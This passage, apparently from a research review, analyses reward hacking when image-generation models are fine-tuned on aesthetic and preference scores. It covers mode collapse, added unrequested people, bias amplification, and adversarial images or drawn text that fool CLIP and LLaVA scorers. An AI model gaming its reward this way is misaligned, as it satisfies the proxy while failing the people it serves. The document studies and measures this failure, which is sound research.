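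GPT-4o's instructions told it to avoid vivid colours, heavy sharpening and oversaturation, the faults that DNO tends to produce, so it was not a neutral judge. In a more convincing study, a hundred volunteers saw pairs of pictures optimised for the aesthetic score and chose the one they would rather have received for the prompt. They preferred MIRA's picture to DNO's about 80% of the time.

When Zhai and colleagues gave DNO more sampling steps but kept the number of optimisation rounds the same, its aesthetic score kept rising. They take this as a sign of reward hacking. It could also mean only that more adjustable noise gives the optimiser more control, which could produce good or bad pictures. The preference study makes reward hacking the likely explanation.

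### Does staying close in the noise keep pictures close?

An obvious safeguard is to forbid large changes to the noise. Zhai and colleagues argue that this cannot work, because a negligible change in the noise can produce a very different picture. Their proof uses a toy model in which each step multiplies the current number by θ and adds fresh noise of spread σ. If |θ| is above 1 and there are many steps, the KL divergence between the outputs from two starting points z₁ and z₂ is about

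(θ² − 1) / (2σ²) · (z₁ − z₂)²

If σ = 1 and the starting points are 0.1 apart, the divergence at θ = 1.1 is about 0.001, and the two outputs are practically indistinguishable. At θ = 100, the divergence is about 50, and the outputs hardly overlap. Since θ can be arbitrarily large, the outputs can differ by any amount even when the starting noise is similar.

The algebra is right, but the proof only rules out a guarantee that covers every possible model. A particular trained model has fixed weights, and how strongly it magnifies small changes is an empirical question. Zhai and colleagues do show examples in which tiny changes to the noise produced markedly different pictures.

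It is also doubtful whether the argument applies to the safeguard in DNO, which Hwang and colleagues describe as a check on whether the noise still has the statistics of a random draw. Two random draws can be far apart and both pass. The results from Hwang and colleagues suggest that such checks can work well if they are thorough enough, at least with a one-step model. So the claim that "noise-space regularization is insufficient" seems true of the version that MIRA was compared with, but too strong as a general rule.

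MIRA instead penalises an estimate of how far the distribution of pictures has moved from what the original noise would have produced. The estimate compares the network's denoising outputs along the two sampling runs. This also kept the pictures closer to the base model's than DNO did on a separate measure, CMMD, which is a distance between two collections of pictures (0.063 for MIRA and 0.281 for DNO).

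MIRA raised the aesthetic score by only 0.28 points, about 8% of DNO's 3.68-point gain and less than choosing the best of 50 pictures would have done. A fair test of the penalty would compare MIRA with DNO stopped early at the same score of 5.65. Without that comparison, it is hard to say how much of MIRA's advantage comes from penalising the right thing and how much from optimising less.

### How close aesthetic rewards have come to noise

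The documented failures from optimising the LAION score are near-identical pictures after fine-tuning, and saturation, cartoon-like artifacts and missing subjects after noise optimisation. Pure noise is documented for runs that optimise file size, but the only evidence of it in aesthetic runs is a general remark on the DDPO project page.

There are two reasons to expect this difference. A change of style affects the scores from the first batch and adds a point or more, so it is easier for training to find than a precise pattern. An adversarial pattern also doesn't need to replace the picture, and in Murray and Gordo's experiments, adding one left the photographs looking the same. The more plausible danger for an aesthetic reward is an attractive painting that gets part of its score from texture nobody notices.

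Sample pictures can't rule that out. A simple check would be to blur the fine-tuned pictures very slightly, or shrink and enlarge them, and score them again. This would keep golden light and a pleasing composition but probably destroy a finely tuned pattern. The greyscale test from *FoCLIP* would be harder to interpret, because it removes the golden light along with any colour pattern. No published account of aesthetic fine-tuning includes a blurring or resizing check of this kind, so it isn't known how much of a score such as 7.4 reflects beauty that people would recognise.

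## Whether a reward that reads the prompt avoids the problem

A reward model that takes the prompt as input can score a golden portrait lower for "a bicycle" than for "a portrait", which pushes training to keep the bicycle in the image. This effect may be weak, because the prompt may barely change the score.

### The part of the score that ignores the prompt

One can write any reward as a sum of two parts:

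r(x, c) = u(x) + v(x, c)

The first part, u(x), is the average score of picture x over all the training prompts. The second, v(x, c), is how far prompt c moves the score above or below that average. For the LAION predictor, v is always zero.

Suppose again that users type only "a bicycle" and "a cake", equally often, and that the scores are as follows.

| Picture | Score for "a bicycle" | Score for "a cake" | u | v |
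|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bicycle photo | 6 | 4 | 5 | +1 or −1 |
| Cake photo | 4 | 6 | 5 | −1 or +1 |
| Portrait in golden light | 6.5 | 6.5 | 6.5 | 0 |
| Bicycle painted in golden light | 7.5 | 5.5 | 6.5 | +1 or −1 |
| Cake painted in golden light | 5.5 | 7.5 | 6.5 | −1 or +1 |

A model that returns the right photo each time has an average reward J of 6, and one that swaps the photos has a J of 4. Unlike an aesthetic score, this reward is higher for the faithful model. The portrait still beats both with 6.5, but a model that can paint a golden bicycle and a golden cake scores highest, with 7.5.

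Training on a prompt-aware reward should therefore usually keep the subject and change what the prompt leaves open, such as the light, medium or setting. It can also override an explicit request. If a prompt asks for a plain pencil sketch, a sketch with a u of 4 that gains 2 points for matching the prompt scores 6, but a golden painting with a u of 6.5 scores higher even though it gains nothing from the prompt.

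Single-image collapse is still possible, but the conditions are stricter than under an aesthetic score. One picture's u must be high enough for it to outscore the best matching picture for every prompt.

### How PickScore, HPSv2 and ImageReward use the prompt

PickScore and HPSv2 are versions of CLIP that their developers fine-tuned on human preferences. Chen and colleagues give the formula for HPS-v2.1, an update of HPSv2: the score is the cosine between the picture's embedding and the prompt's. If both embeddings have length 1, this is the dot product e(x)·t(c), where t(c) is the embedding of the prompt. Let t₀ be the average of t(c) over the training prompts. Then

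e(x)·t(c) = e(x)·t₀ + e(x)·(t(c) − t₀)

The first term is u(x) and the second is v(x, c). The first has the same form as the LAION predictor, a·e(x) + b, with t₀ in place of a. A preference model of this kind therefore contains a linear score that depends only on the image, although t₀ may point in a different direction from a.

The sizes of the two parts depend partly on how similar the prompts are. For a long list of prompts, the squared length of t₀ is about the average cosine between two prompts' embeddings. For example, if that average were 0.5, t₀ and the typical difference t(c) − t₀ would both have a length of 0.71. If it were 0.8, the lengths would be 0.89 and 0.45. So a list of similar prompts, such as 45 animal names, should make a prompt-aware reward behave more like a prompt-agnostic one.

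ImageReward uses BLIP, another network trained on pictures and text. BLIP combines the two through cross-attention, in which the text features draw on the picture features before the network computes a score. This score doesn't split into dot products, but averaging it over prompts still gives u(x).

The training data also favour looks. *Bias at the End of the Score*, by Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues, describes how developers collected the data for three reward models. PickScore's data came from visitors to a web app, who typed prompts and chose between the resulting pictures. ImageReward's annotators rated each picture's match to the prompt, fidelity and harmlessness before ranking the pictures overall. HPSv2's annotators considered both match to the prompt and image quality, but quality took precedence.

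In all three cases, people compared pictures made for the same prompt. When both pictures show a bicycle, v is similar for both, so the model mainly learns about looks from the choice. The training data probably contained few cases in which people chose between a beautiful portrait and an ordinary bicycle for the prompt "a bicycle".

*Enhancing Reward Models for High-quality Image Generation* gives a rough idea of how well looks alone predict such choices. Its HP model, trained on preferences but given only the image, matched human choices on 65.0% of labelled pairs. PickScore matched 74.8%, HPSv2 67.0%, ImageReward 64.6% and the LAION predictor 50.9%, hardly better than chance.

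HP thus achieved about 60% of PickScore's advantage over guessing without reading the prompt. The two models also differ in other ways, and both, unlike ImageReward, had trained on the kind of data used in the test. Still, a preference model could do fairly well on such a test with a large u and a modest v.

### Four kinds of reward on one image model

Hong and colleagues compared prompt-aware rewards by training Janus-Pro, which builds images from a sequence of tokens instead of removing noise. They ran about 3,000 steps of policy-gradient training with each reward and tracked several scores not used in training.

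| Training reward | What it judges | Result |
|---|---|---|
| HPS (HPSv2) | Human preference | Vivid, oversaturated pictures with less accurate objects and positions |
| Grounding DINO | Whether an object detector finds what the prompt asked for | Simple scenes centred on the objects, with less variety and realism |
| ORM | Whether a fine-tuned multimodal language model finds that picture and prompt match | Much the same as with Grounding DINO |
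| HPS and Grounding DINO together | Both | Steadier, moderate gains, but still oversaturated |

Each reward mostly improved its own score and closely related ones. Training on HPS raised the LAION aesthetic score but lowered the measures of content. Training on Grounding DINO or ORM raised the prompt-matching scores but lowered those for looks and preference. The HPS run began to break down shortly after step 1,200. Clark and colleagues, who used a different image model and reward backpropagation, had also found that HPSv2 made pictures more colourful and less photorealistic, so this bias seems to come from the reward.

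Structural faults appeared under all four settings. Tennis rackets bent impossibly, people had extra limbs, and one picture showed a human body with a bear's head. Hong and colleagues call this a universal pattern of reward hacking, but their evidence that the rewards failed to remove such faults is stronger than their evidence that the rewards caused them. A fault detector, described below, gave scores that did not rise meaningfully in any run. We would also expect flat scores if the base model already made the same mistakes.

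To test the reward models directly, the researchers collected 202 pairs of pictures. Both pictures in a pair had the same prompt, but only one had visible faults.

| Scorer | Preferred the sound picture | Tie | Preferred the faulty picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 |
| HPSv2 | 108 | 0 | 94 |
| LAION predictor | 84 | 0 | 118 |
| Grounding DINO | 46 | 143 | 13 |
| ORM | 39 | 149 | 14 |
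| ArtifactReward | 161 | 2 | 39 |

Grounding DINO and ORM usually gave both pictures the same score, which is unsurprising because they check whether a racket is present, not whether it is usable. When their scores differed, the better picture scored higher about three-quarters of the time. HPSv2 did little better than chance, so training on it would do almost nothing to discourage deformed hands.

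ArtifactReward is the detector that Hong and colleagues built to fill this gap. It uses Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, a language model that can look at pictures, and asks whether the picture contains unrealistic artifacts. The score is the probability of "no" as a share of the two possible answers:

R = p_no / (p_yes + p_no)

The researchers left the language model's weights alone and improved the question, using about 200 labelled pictures:

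1. The model judges the pictures with the current question.
2. A program collects the ones it got wrong, and a language model proposes reasons and new wordings.
3. The program scores each wording by the probability it gives to the correct labels, and keeps the best few for the next round.

The final instructions to the model are to focus on lighting, object placement and blending errors, and to ignore deliberate styles and surreal elements. They are the same for every picture and don't include the user's prompt, so ArtifactReward is prompt-agnostic. Hong and colleagues used it only alongside rewards that read the prompt.

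They then had GPT-4o grade pictures from WISE, a set of prompts that require some knowledge of the world, such as one for the traditional food of the Mid-Autumn Festival. The supplement by Hong and colleagues gives these results for the larger version of Janus-Pro:

| Training reward | Consistency with the prompt | Realism | Aesthetic quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 0.434 | 0.547 | 0.553 |
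| HPS | 0.416 | 0.475 | 0.653 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.445 | 0.517 | 0.544 |
| ORM | 0.442 | 0.580 | 0.598 |
| HPS and Grounding DINO | 0.478 | 0.570 | 0.676 |
| HPS and ArtifactReward | 0.426 | 0.661 | 0.582 |
| All three | 0.478 | 0.647 | 0.588 |

HPS alone made the pictures more attractive but less realistic and slightly less faithful to the prompt. Adding Grounding DINO raised all three grades above the base model's, a better result than calling combined rewards a partial fix suggests. Adding ArtifactReward to HPS greatly improved realism but left faithfulness to the prompt below the base model's, as one might expect, since ArtifactReward does not take the prompt as input.

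The smaller version of Janus-Pro, however, improved with HPS as its only reward. Its consistency rose from 0.242 to 0.296 and its realism from 0.355 to 0.452. GPT-4o's grades are another proxy, and they may not reflect the deformities. But a weak base model can apparently gain from a flawed reward that harms a stronger one, perhaps because the weak model has more ordinary mistakes to correct.

### The same face for different prompts

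Chen and colleagues studied what they call preference mode collapse, in which a model's pictures converge on a narrow look that the reward scores highly. They fine-tuned FLUX.1-dev, a flow-matching model, on HPS-v2.1. Their test has 3,200 prompts, with 800 each for faces, art styles, layouts and tones. The prompts explicitly ask for different things, so a model that follows them has to produce varied pictures.

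They used a separate measure for each kind of variety:

- For faces, they computed the average cosine between embeddings from a face-recognition network. A higher number means that the faces are more alike.
- For styles, they estimated how much of a collection of real paintings the model's pictures cover, by finding the nearest painting to each picture.
- For layouts, they measured how little the positions of objects overlap between pictures for the same prompt.
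- For tones, they added the standard deviations of saturation, brightness and contrast.

| Model | Similarity of faces | Style coverage | Layout variety | Tonal variety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-dev, the base model | 0.280 | 0.179 | 0.563 | 0.408 |
| After DanceGRPO | 0.348 | 0.130 | 0.488 | 0.259 |
| After Flow-GRPO | 0.391 | 0.044 | 0.389 | 0.168 |
| After D²-Align | 0.251 | 0.253 | 0.636 | 0.412 |

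DanceGRPO and Flow-GRPO are both policy-gradient methods, and each ran for 300 steps. With Flow-GRPO, the model lost three quarters of its style coverage and more than half of its tonal variety, while its HPS-v2.1 score rose from 0.310 to 0.367. Its score on a separate aesthetic predictor fell from 6.42 to 5.89, so even the gain in looks did not appear on a second measure.

This differs from the ordinary loss of variety among seeds. The face, style and tone tests use prompts that request different results, so if the images look the same, the model is not following part of the prompt. In the published examples, different descriptions of people produced nearly identical faces, and requests for black and white or dim lighting produced the model's usual look. The layout measure compares images for a single prompt, so it could fall even if every image followed the prompt.

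Twenty people compared results from five models and chose the one that best showed the requested variety. For tone, they chose the base model 26.7% of the time and the Flow-GRPO model 7.7% of the time.

The collapse was still far from a single image, since the average face similarity was 0.391 and identical embeddings would score 1. After Flow-GRPO, the score on GenEval, the object test, fell from 0.663 to 0.517. The model had become worse at drawing the requested objects but still drew them in many cases.

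Chen and colleagues attribute the sameness to biases built into the reward model. In one of their examples, HPS-v2.1 gave a high score to a glossy, overworked picture for a prompt asking for minimalism. Adding "realistic" to the prompt lowered the score. In the notation above, the gloss raised u by more than the mismatch lowered v.

Their method, D²-Align, is a partial test of this explanation. Before fine-tuning the image model, it learns one vector b and uses it to shift every prompt's embedding. With the published settings, and ignoring some rescaling, the shifted embedding is about t(c) + 2b, so the score becomes

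e(x)·t(c) + 2·e(x)·b

The added term contains no prompt, so the correction mainly changes u. The fine-tuned model ended with more variety than the base model on all four measures, which supports the idea that u caused the sameness. But D²-Align fine-tuned the image model for only 20 steps and reached a lower HPS-v2.1 score (0.343), so some of the benefit may have come from optimising less.

### Changes that the prompt does not forbid

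In 2026, researchers described several recurring ways that image models satisfy a prompt's wording but add something nobody requested. In *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) built a reward model from a diffusion model. It reads the prompt and scores the compressed image before the decoder turns it into pixels. They trained it on about 800,000 human comparisons and used it to fine-tune Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium.

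At first, held-out PickScore rose along with the new reward, but later it stalled or fell. By step 780, the model sometimes added people to scenes whose prompts didn't mention any, and it had drifted towards anime and illustration when the prompt didn't ask for a photograph.

Both habits fit the split into u and v well. If the reward model gives higher scores to pictures with people, adding a hiker to "a mountain lake" raises u, and the lake still satisfies v. Liu and colleagues found that their reward tended to score an attractive picture with a small mismatch above a plainer one that followed the prompt strictly. They show examples of the two habits but don't count them, so it is unclear how often an ordinary user would get a person they didn't ask for. The penalties and extra training losses they tried delayed the habits.

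Abdel Magid and colleagues studied more harmful changes. They optimised the starting noise instead of fine-tuning the model, so their results show which changes a reward favours, but not how a fine-tuned model would behave. With prompts describing ordinary scenes, such as someone holding a cellphone, optimising for PickScore increased the share of pictures that a classifier flagged as sexual. The average increase was 19 percentage points for female subjects and 7 for male subjects.

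They also began with pictures of people of different races and optimised them under prompts that did not mention race, such as "a photo of a doctor". A classifier based on photographs of people who had reported their own race labelled the subjects before and after. Among pictures that began with a Black subject, these shares ended with a White label:

| Reward | Black subjects labelled White afterwards |
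|---|---|
| HPS | 86.1% |
| ImageReward | 80.5% |
| CLIP | 32.8% |
| PickScore | 8.0% |
| LAION aesthetic predictor | 5.7% |
| Fine detail only (control) | 10.4% |

The control reward favoured fine detail and was not trained on human data, so its 10.4% is a rough measure of how much changes when the noise moves for unrelated reasons. The figures for HPS and ImageReward were far higher, although both take the prompt as input. The LAION predictor, which ignores the prompt, scored below the control. The classifier relied on CLIP embeddings and surely made mistakes, but mistakes alone are unlikely to explain such a large difference between rewards.

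Scores for existing pictures help to explain the result. The researchers compared sets of pictures that differed mainly in the subject's race or gender. HPS and ImageReward ranked White subjects highest whether the prompt's description was flattering or unflattering, such as "dishonest". Because this preference persists when the prompt changes, it is part of u.

VQAScore, which queries a language model on whether the picture shows the text, behaved differently. It ranked White subjects above Black subjects for positive descriptions and below them for negative ones. This bias is in v and exists only because the scorer reads the prompt. Across scorers, there was also a tendency to favour men for mostly male occupations and women for mostly female ones. This bias is in v too, because a reward that ignores the prompt cannot link a gender to an occupation.

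### Fooling the part that reads the prompt

A picture can also raise v without doing what the prompt asks. Black and colleagues used LLaVA, a language model that can process pictures, to reward pictures for matching prompts that named a number of animals. Stable Diffusion was poor at counting, and the fine-tuned model learned to draw text that loosely resembled the number instead of drawing the right number of animals. LLaVA rewarded these pictures anyway.

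Security researchers call this a typographic attack, in which writing in a picture misleads a network about what the picture shows. The pictures still varied with the prompt, because a different number required different writing. A test that checked only for this variation would have missed the problem, which anyone could have found by counting the animals.

One picture can also score highly with CLIP for many prompts, which brings back the original problem. Freiberger, Kun and colleagues (2023), in *Fooling Contrastive Language-Image Pre-trained Models with CLIPMasterPrints*, searched for single pictures that CLIP would match to many texts. They started with a random image and the titles and artists of ten famous paintings. At each step, the program found the title that matched worst and changed the pixels to improve that match. After 1,000 steps, the picture had a cosine similarity of 0.54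 or 0.55 with every title, while the real paintings scored between 0.27 and 0.33 with their own titles.

The resulting picture, which the researchers call a CLIPMasterPrint, is unrecognisable to people. Its scores are almost the same for all ten titles, so v is close to zero and nearly all of the score is u. For these ten prompts, CLIP scores this picture higher than the ten correct ones. A prompt-aware reward can therefore have the same kind of optimum as an aesthetic score.

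Freiberger and colleagues trace the weakness to a gap between CLIP's embeddings of pictures and texts. Ordinary pictures occupy one region of the embedding space and texts another, and even well-matched pairs usually reach a cosine similarity of only about 0.3. The embedding of an unusual picture can lie outside the picture region and closer to many texts at once. The attack also raised scores for related texts that the search had not used.

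It is less clear that fine-tuning could find such a picture, since the strongest version of the attack changed pixels freely. But the researchers also searched among pictures that Stable Diffusion's decoder can produce, using only CLIP's scores. After 18,000 rounds with about 31 candidates each, they found one that scored between 0.32 and 0.38, matching or beating all ten paintings, so the decoder is not a complete defence. The denoising network may still prevent this, since the search bypassed it by giving compressed pictures directly to the decoder. The researchers tested CLIP and similar models, not PickScore or HPSv2. But TextCraftor's drift towards a specific image under PickScore shows that fine-tuning on a preference model can collapse.

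Fine-tuning on CLIP's matching score can make a model much worse. *Enhancing Reward Models for High-quality Image Generation* used DRaFT to train a fast version of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large on several rewards. With CLIP as the reward, the GenEval score fell from 0.69 to 0.13. The model passed 38% of the tests that asked for a single object, down from 99%, and its LAION aesthetic score fell from 6.29 to 5.18. The researchers call this a training collapse. They don't report the model's CLIP score after the collapse, so the cause could be reward hacking or an unstable run.

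The preference models did much less damage in the same experiments. GenEval was 0.70 after training on ImageReward, 0.69 after HPSv2 and 0.66 after PickScore. A prompt-aware reward can therefore leave the requested objects almost intact, at least in a run of moderate length. The small drop after training on PickScore came mainly from wrong colours.

Training on HP, the reward that scores only the picture, did not cause a collapse either. The average CLIP score for the match between picture and prompt was 0.340 before training and 0.342 after, and human judges preferred the new pictures to the base model's in 70.9% of comparisons. HP does not reward following the prompt, so the base model's tendency to do so must have survived the training. That tendency did not survive training on CLIP, the reward that most directly measures how well the picture matches the prompt.

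## How common the failure is

The runs on HP and CLIP show that the type of reward is a poor predictor of how a run will end. Only a count of real runs could show how often training ends in collapse.

The measured failure rate depends on which runs one counts. Some experiments push an aesthetic score as high as it will go without safeguards, while in others the developers take ordinary precautions, such as a KL penalty or early stopping. The rate could be very different among finished models that people use. A method might collapse every time someone leaves it running but never lead to a collapsed product, because developers stop the run in time or discard the result.

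Hong and colleagues argue that any reward chosen in advance covers only part of what people want and is therefore open to hacking. Their argument doesn't establish how often hacking happens. A limited search found no study that repeated the same training many times and counted the collapses. The best evidence, from comparisons with three or five runs per method, suggests that unrestrained training on an aesthetic score usually does damage if it goes on long enough. The evidence for the other two groups is much weaker.

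### Measuring a collapse

Researchers detect semantic collapse by scoring the pictures with a held-out reward that takes the prompt as input, usually ImageReward, HPSv2 or PickScore. ImageReward changes the most, from an average of about 0.9 for Stable Diffusion 1.5 on the names of common animals to below −1 for the worst fine-tuned models. HPSv2 falls only from 0.28 to about 0.23 over the same range, so a change of 0.01 can matter.

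Because these scores also depend on how good an image looks, an average can hide complete failure on a few prompts. Suppose a model starts with an average of 0.93, and training raises the score to 1.2 for nine animals in ten but lowers it to −2 for the tenth, because its pictures no longer show the animal. The new average is 0.88, only slightly below the original.

To measure diversity collapse, researchers generate many pictures and average the distance between pairs. LPIPS compares two pictures location by location, using the internal features of an image-recognition network, so it counts the same wolf moved to the left as a difference. DreamSim turns each picture into one list of numbers and compares the lists, which should make it less sensitive to such shifts. Neither measure separates useful variety from useless variety, so ten different smears of colour would count as varied.

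It also matters which pairs go into the average. *Diffusion Fine-Tuning via Reparameterized Policy Gradient of the Soft Q-Function* (Kang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) uses all possible pairs. With 32 pictures for each of 45 animals, every picture has 1,439 partners, and only 31 of them (2.2%) come from the same prompt, so the average almost entirely compares pictures of different animals. If the model returned one fixed picture for each animal, the average would fall by about 2% at most. *Noise-Space Reward Alignment for Few-Step Generative Models* (Shin, Yun and colleagues, 2026) uses only pairs that share a prompt. This measure would detect that one picture was being repeated for each animal, but it couldn't show whether different animals had the same picture.

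| What the model returns | Distance within a prompt | Distance over all pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Varied pictures | High | High |
| One picture for each prompt | Zero | Almost unchanged |
| One picture for all prompts | Zero | Zero |

Telling these cases apart requires both measures. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Alignment as Variational Expectation-Maximization*, tracked both during training, but their results table gives only the distance over all pairs. An LPIPS value of 0.5 therefore means different things in different papers.

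### What happened to the baselines

These three papers each propose a way to prevent reward hacking and compare it with existing methods, the baselines. They all use the LAION aesthetic predictor as a reward and animal names as prompts. They share four authors and come largely from one group at KAIST, a South Korean university, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between separate laboratories would be.

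In the table below, the rows for Stable Diffusion 1.5 come from Lee and colleagues, the row for the larger Stable Diffusion XL comes from Kang and colleagues, and the row for SANA-Sprint, a fast model that needs only one to four sampling steps, comes from Shin and colleagues. TDPO is a policy-gradient method designed to limit over-optimisation.

| Base model and method | Aesthetic score | ImageReward | LPIPS distance |
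|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, DDPO | 5.40 → 6.83 | 0.90 → 0.27 | 0.65 → 0.48 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, TDPO | 5.40 → 6.78 | 0.90 → 0.51 | 0.65 → 0.39 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, DRaFT | 5.40 → 7.22 | 0.90 → 0.19 | 0.65 → 0.46 |
| Stable Diffusion XL, DRaFT | 5.45 → 7.18 | 0.88 → 0.91 | 0.59 → 0.49 |
| SANA-Sprint (four steps), Flow-GRPO | 6.18 → 6.67 | 0.98 → 0.56 | 0.63 → 0.58 |

Diversity fell in every row, and ImageReward fell in every row except the one for DRaFT on the larger version of Stable Diffusion. DRaFT brought both versions to almost the same aesthetic score, about 7.2, but the smaller model lost most of its ImageReward score while the larger one lost none. The larger model's DreamSim distance still fell by a third, from 0.72 to 0.48. A larger model may be better able to make a picture prettier without losing the animal, but the two runs came from different papers with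 slightly different prompts, so other settings could also explain the gap.

Collapse has been reported at a range of aesthetic scores. Kang and colleagues followed each method until it first reached 8.0, where they report severe semantic collapse in the baselines. ReFL and DRaFT got high scores while their held-out rewards and diversity dropped sharply. DDPO never reached 8.0, but its diversity still collapsed quickly. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, the damage to content is plain by 6.8 to 7.2, and on SANA-Sprint it shows at 6.67, after a gain of only half a point.

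But a model can reach a high aesthetic score without losing content. Kang and colleagues' method reached an aesthetic score of 7.87 with an ImageReward of 1.14, and Lee and colleagues' method reached 8.04 with 0.95. Both ended above the base model. Both also lost variety, as their LPIPS distances fell from 0.65 to 0.56 and 0.53. Some loss of variety seems nearly universal when a model is fine-tuned this hard on an aesthetic score, while loss of content depends much more on the method.

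Kang and colleagues also show pictures from four stages of a DRaFT run. As the score rises, the animals turn into abstract textures and the backgrounds converge on much the same pattern. This outcome differs from the attractive, repeated pictures in earlier accounts, and the images are better evidence than the general remark on the DDPO project page.

The timing of the collapse is less precise. Lee and colleagues took their DRaFT figures from epoch 40 of 100 and their DDPO figures from epoch 400 of 500, because these were the last checkpoints (saved versions of the model) before what they considered collapse. They plotted progress every ten epochs, so DRaFT probably collapsed between epochs 40 and 50. If an epoch is one batch of 64 pictures, that is roughly 2,600 to 3,200 pictures for DRaFT and about ten times as many for DDPO.

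The averages also hide large differences between runs. Lee and colleagues trained each method with three random seeds, and DDPO's ImageReward of 0.27 has a standard deviation of 1.01. In any set of three numbers, the lowest is at least 0.58 standard deviations below the mean and the highest at least 0.58 above it. So at least one DDPO run averaged −0.3 or lower, and at least one averaged 0.85 or higher. With the same settings at the same epoch, one seed had lowered the model's score by more than a point, while another had left it almost as high as the base model's.

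A single run can mislead in either direction. The two papers on Stable Diffusion cover unrestrained training with DDPO, DRaFT and ReFL, using three seeds each time, or about 18 runs in all. The averages got worse for every method, but the papers don't report how many runs collapsed by any fixed standard. From these runs, we can say only that the failure usually appears by an aesthetic score of about 7 or 8 when the prompts are animal names.

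### With the usual precautions

A KL penalty is the most common precaution, and results with it in these papers range from slight damage to almost complete loss of content. The worst result came from a test in which Kang and colleagues limited each method to 15,360 queries of the aesthetic predictor. They trained on the 45 animals and then prompted for six others, including a snail and a lobster.

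| Method, all with a KL penalty | Aesthetic score | ImageReward | DreamSim distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO+KL | 6.63 | −1.35 | 0.44 |
| SEIKO-UCB | 7.49 | −1.08 | 0.32 |
| SEIKO-Bootstrap | 7.80 | −1.69 | 0.24 |
| The proposed method (two versions) | 7.87 | 1.10 and 1.14 | 0.54 and 0.53 |

PPO+KL is DDPO with a KL penalty. Its ImageReward has a standard deviation of 1.30 over three seeds, so even the best run may have averaged as little as −0.6. Its aesthetic score of 6.63 is modest given such poor ImageReward, which suggests that some of these runs may have failed without exploiting the aesthetic score much.

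SEIKO's results have another possible explanation. The method sends gradients back through a copy of the aesthetic predictor, which it trains on the scores it has collected so far, and it adds a bonus for pictures the copy is uncertain about. The image model may have exploited errors in the copy that the real predictor doesn't have.

Kang and colleagues say that their method beats SEIKO "under an identical KL regularization framework", but they set the penalty weight to 1 for their method and 0.01 for SEIKO, the value in SEIKO's published code. The two weights may not be on the same scale, because the methods compute the penalty differently. Still, SEIKO's failure is only weak evidence that KL penalties fail, because its penalty may have been too small.

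Flow-GRPO's run on SANA-Sprint also used a small KL weight of 0.001. Shin and colleagues describe its result at four sampling steps as severe over-optimisation, which seems too strong for the aesthetic reward. LPIPS fell by 0.05 and ImageReward by 0.42, each about one standard deviation across five seeds. Both drops are probably real, but the pictures still varied and mostly matched their prompts.

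The word fits their other experiment much better. When the reward favoured small JPEG files, Flow-GRPO cut the average file size by 78%, while ImageReward fell from 0.98 to −2.00 and the LPIPS distance between images for the same prompt fell from 0.64 to 0.11. These images had become both wrong and nearly identical. Both rewards ignore the prompt, and the two experiments used the same image model, method and KL weight, although the learning rate was about three times higher for file size. The damage from a prompt-agnostic reward can therefore range from mild to total, depending on how easily the model can raise the reward.

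With one sampling step, Flow-GRPO barely changed the average aesthetic score, which went from 6.28 to 6.27 on SANA-Sprint and stayed at 6.11 on SD-Turbo, another fast model. Runs that can't raise the score can't show reward hacking, so anyone counting collapses has to decide whether to include them. Including them would lower the rate without making the method any safer.

The other common precaution is to stop training early. *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026) points out that this halts training before the collapse but leaves the cause in place. The DDPO and DRaFT figures in the table of baselines are in effect early-stopping results, because Lee and colleagues used the last checkpoint before collapse, yet ImageReward had already fallen from 0.90 to 0.27 and 0.19. Stopping when the pictures start to look obviously broken is therefore too late. A developer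 who stopped at the first clear fall in ImageReward would have kept more of the content and accepted a lower aesthetic score.

A single collapse rate "with precautions" would therefore mean little. A strong enough penalty or an early enough stop prevents collapse almost by definition, because it keeps the model close to the base model. It would be more useful to know how often collapse occurs at a given gain in score, but nobody seems to have published that for more than a few seeds.

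### How the choice of comparisons shapes the evidence

Researchers who propose a remedy, even in good faith, need baselines that fail, because otherwise there is no problem to fix. Kang and colleagues compared all methods up to an aesthetic score of 8.0, which is fair, but the older methods had already failed by that score. A comparison that ended at 6.5 would probably have shown much smaller differences.

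Shin and colleagues chose the settings for every method, including their own, by the aesthetic score alone. They discarded settings under which the score dropped abruptly or kept falling, then picked the best remaining one whose score rose stably with three seeds. This procedure favours settings that optimise the score hard and doesn't penalise lost content or variety, so the results probably overstate how often a developer who looked at the pictures would encounter reward hacking.

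For Flow-GRPO on SANA-Sprint, the search covered five learning rates and five KL weights. If it included every combination with three seeds, there were 75 runs, about as many as are needed to estimate a failure rate. The published results show how different KL weights did at the chosen learning rate, but not how often content or variety collapsed across all the runs. Publishing the held-out scores of discarded runs would take researchers little effort and would show how common collapse is better than another comparison of chosen settings.

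The choice of which checkpoint to show can also hide collapse. Kang and colleagues show sample pictures from when each method reached a score of 8.0, or its maximum if it never did, so readers see DRaFT at its worst. Lee and colleagues show DDPO and DRaFT at the last checkpoint before significant collapse. Neither choice is wrong, but someone who judged DRaFT by its sample pictures would form a very different opinion of it depending on the paper.

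Lee and colleagues also mixed pictures from several runs in their samples. A row of seven pictures from three runs could therefore look fairly varied even if each run had converged on a single picture. This makes the repeated backgrounds they point out in the DDPO and DRaFT samples stronger evidence of lost variety.

The test probably makes collapse more likely. All three papers use the 45 animal names from the DDPO experiments or another list of 40, and short, similar prompts make it easier for the pictures to converge. The runs are also long. Kang and colleagues allowed DRaFT up to 2,000 steps with 64 pictures each, or 128,000 pictures in total, while the run by Clark and colleagues that ended in near-identical images used 8,000.

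Publication also biases the evidence. Teams have more reason to write a paper about aesthetic fine-tuning when their model collapses than when training goes smoothly, but companies may prefer not to describe failures in their products. I see no good way to tell which effect is stronger.

### What developers report

Reports on finished models give a different view because their developers want good pictures more than a high score on one reward. *DiT-Air* (Chen, Qian and colleagues, 2025) describes an image model from Apple and reports its scores after each stage of training. The last stage used a method similar to DRaFT with HPSv2, a reward that takes the prompt into account, so this isn't a test of an aesthetic score.

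| After this stage | PickScore | GenEval | LAION aesthetic score | FID (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining at the higher resolution | 20.7 | 74.2 | 5.62 | 13.0 |
| Supervised fine-tuning on selected pictures | 21.5 | 79.0 | 5.89 | 22.5 |
| Reward fine-tuning | 22.1 | 82.9 | 6.21 | 32.2 |

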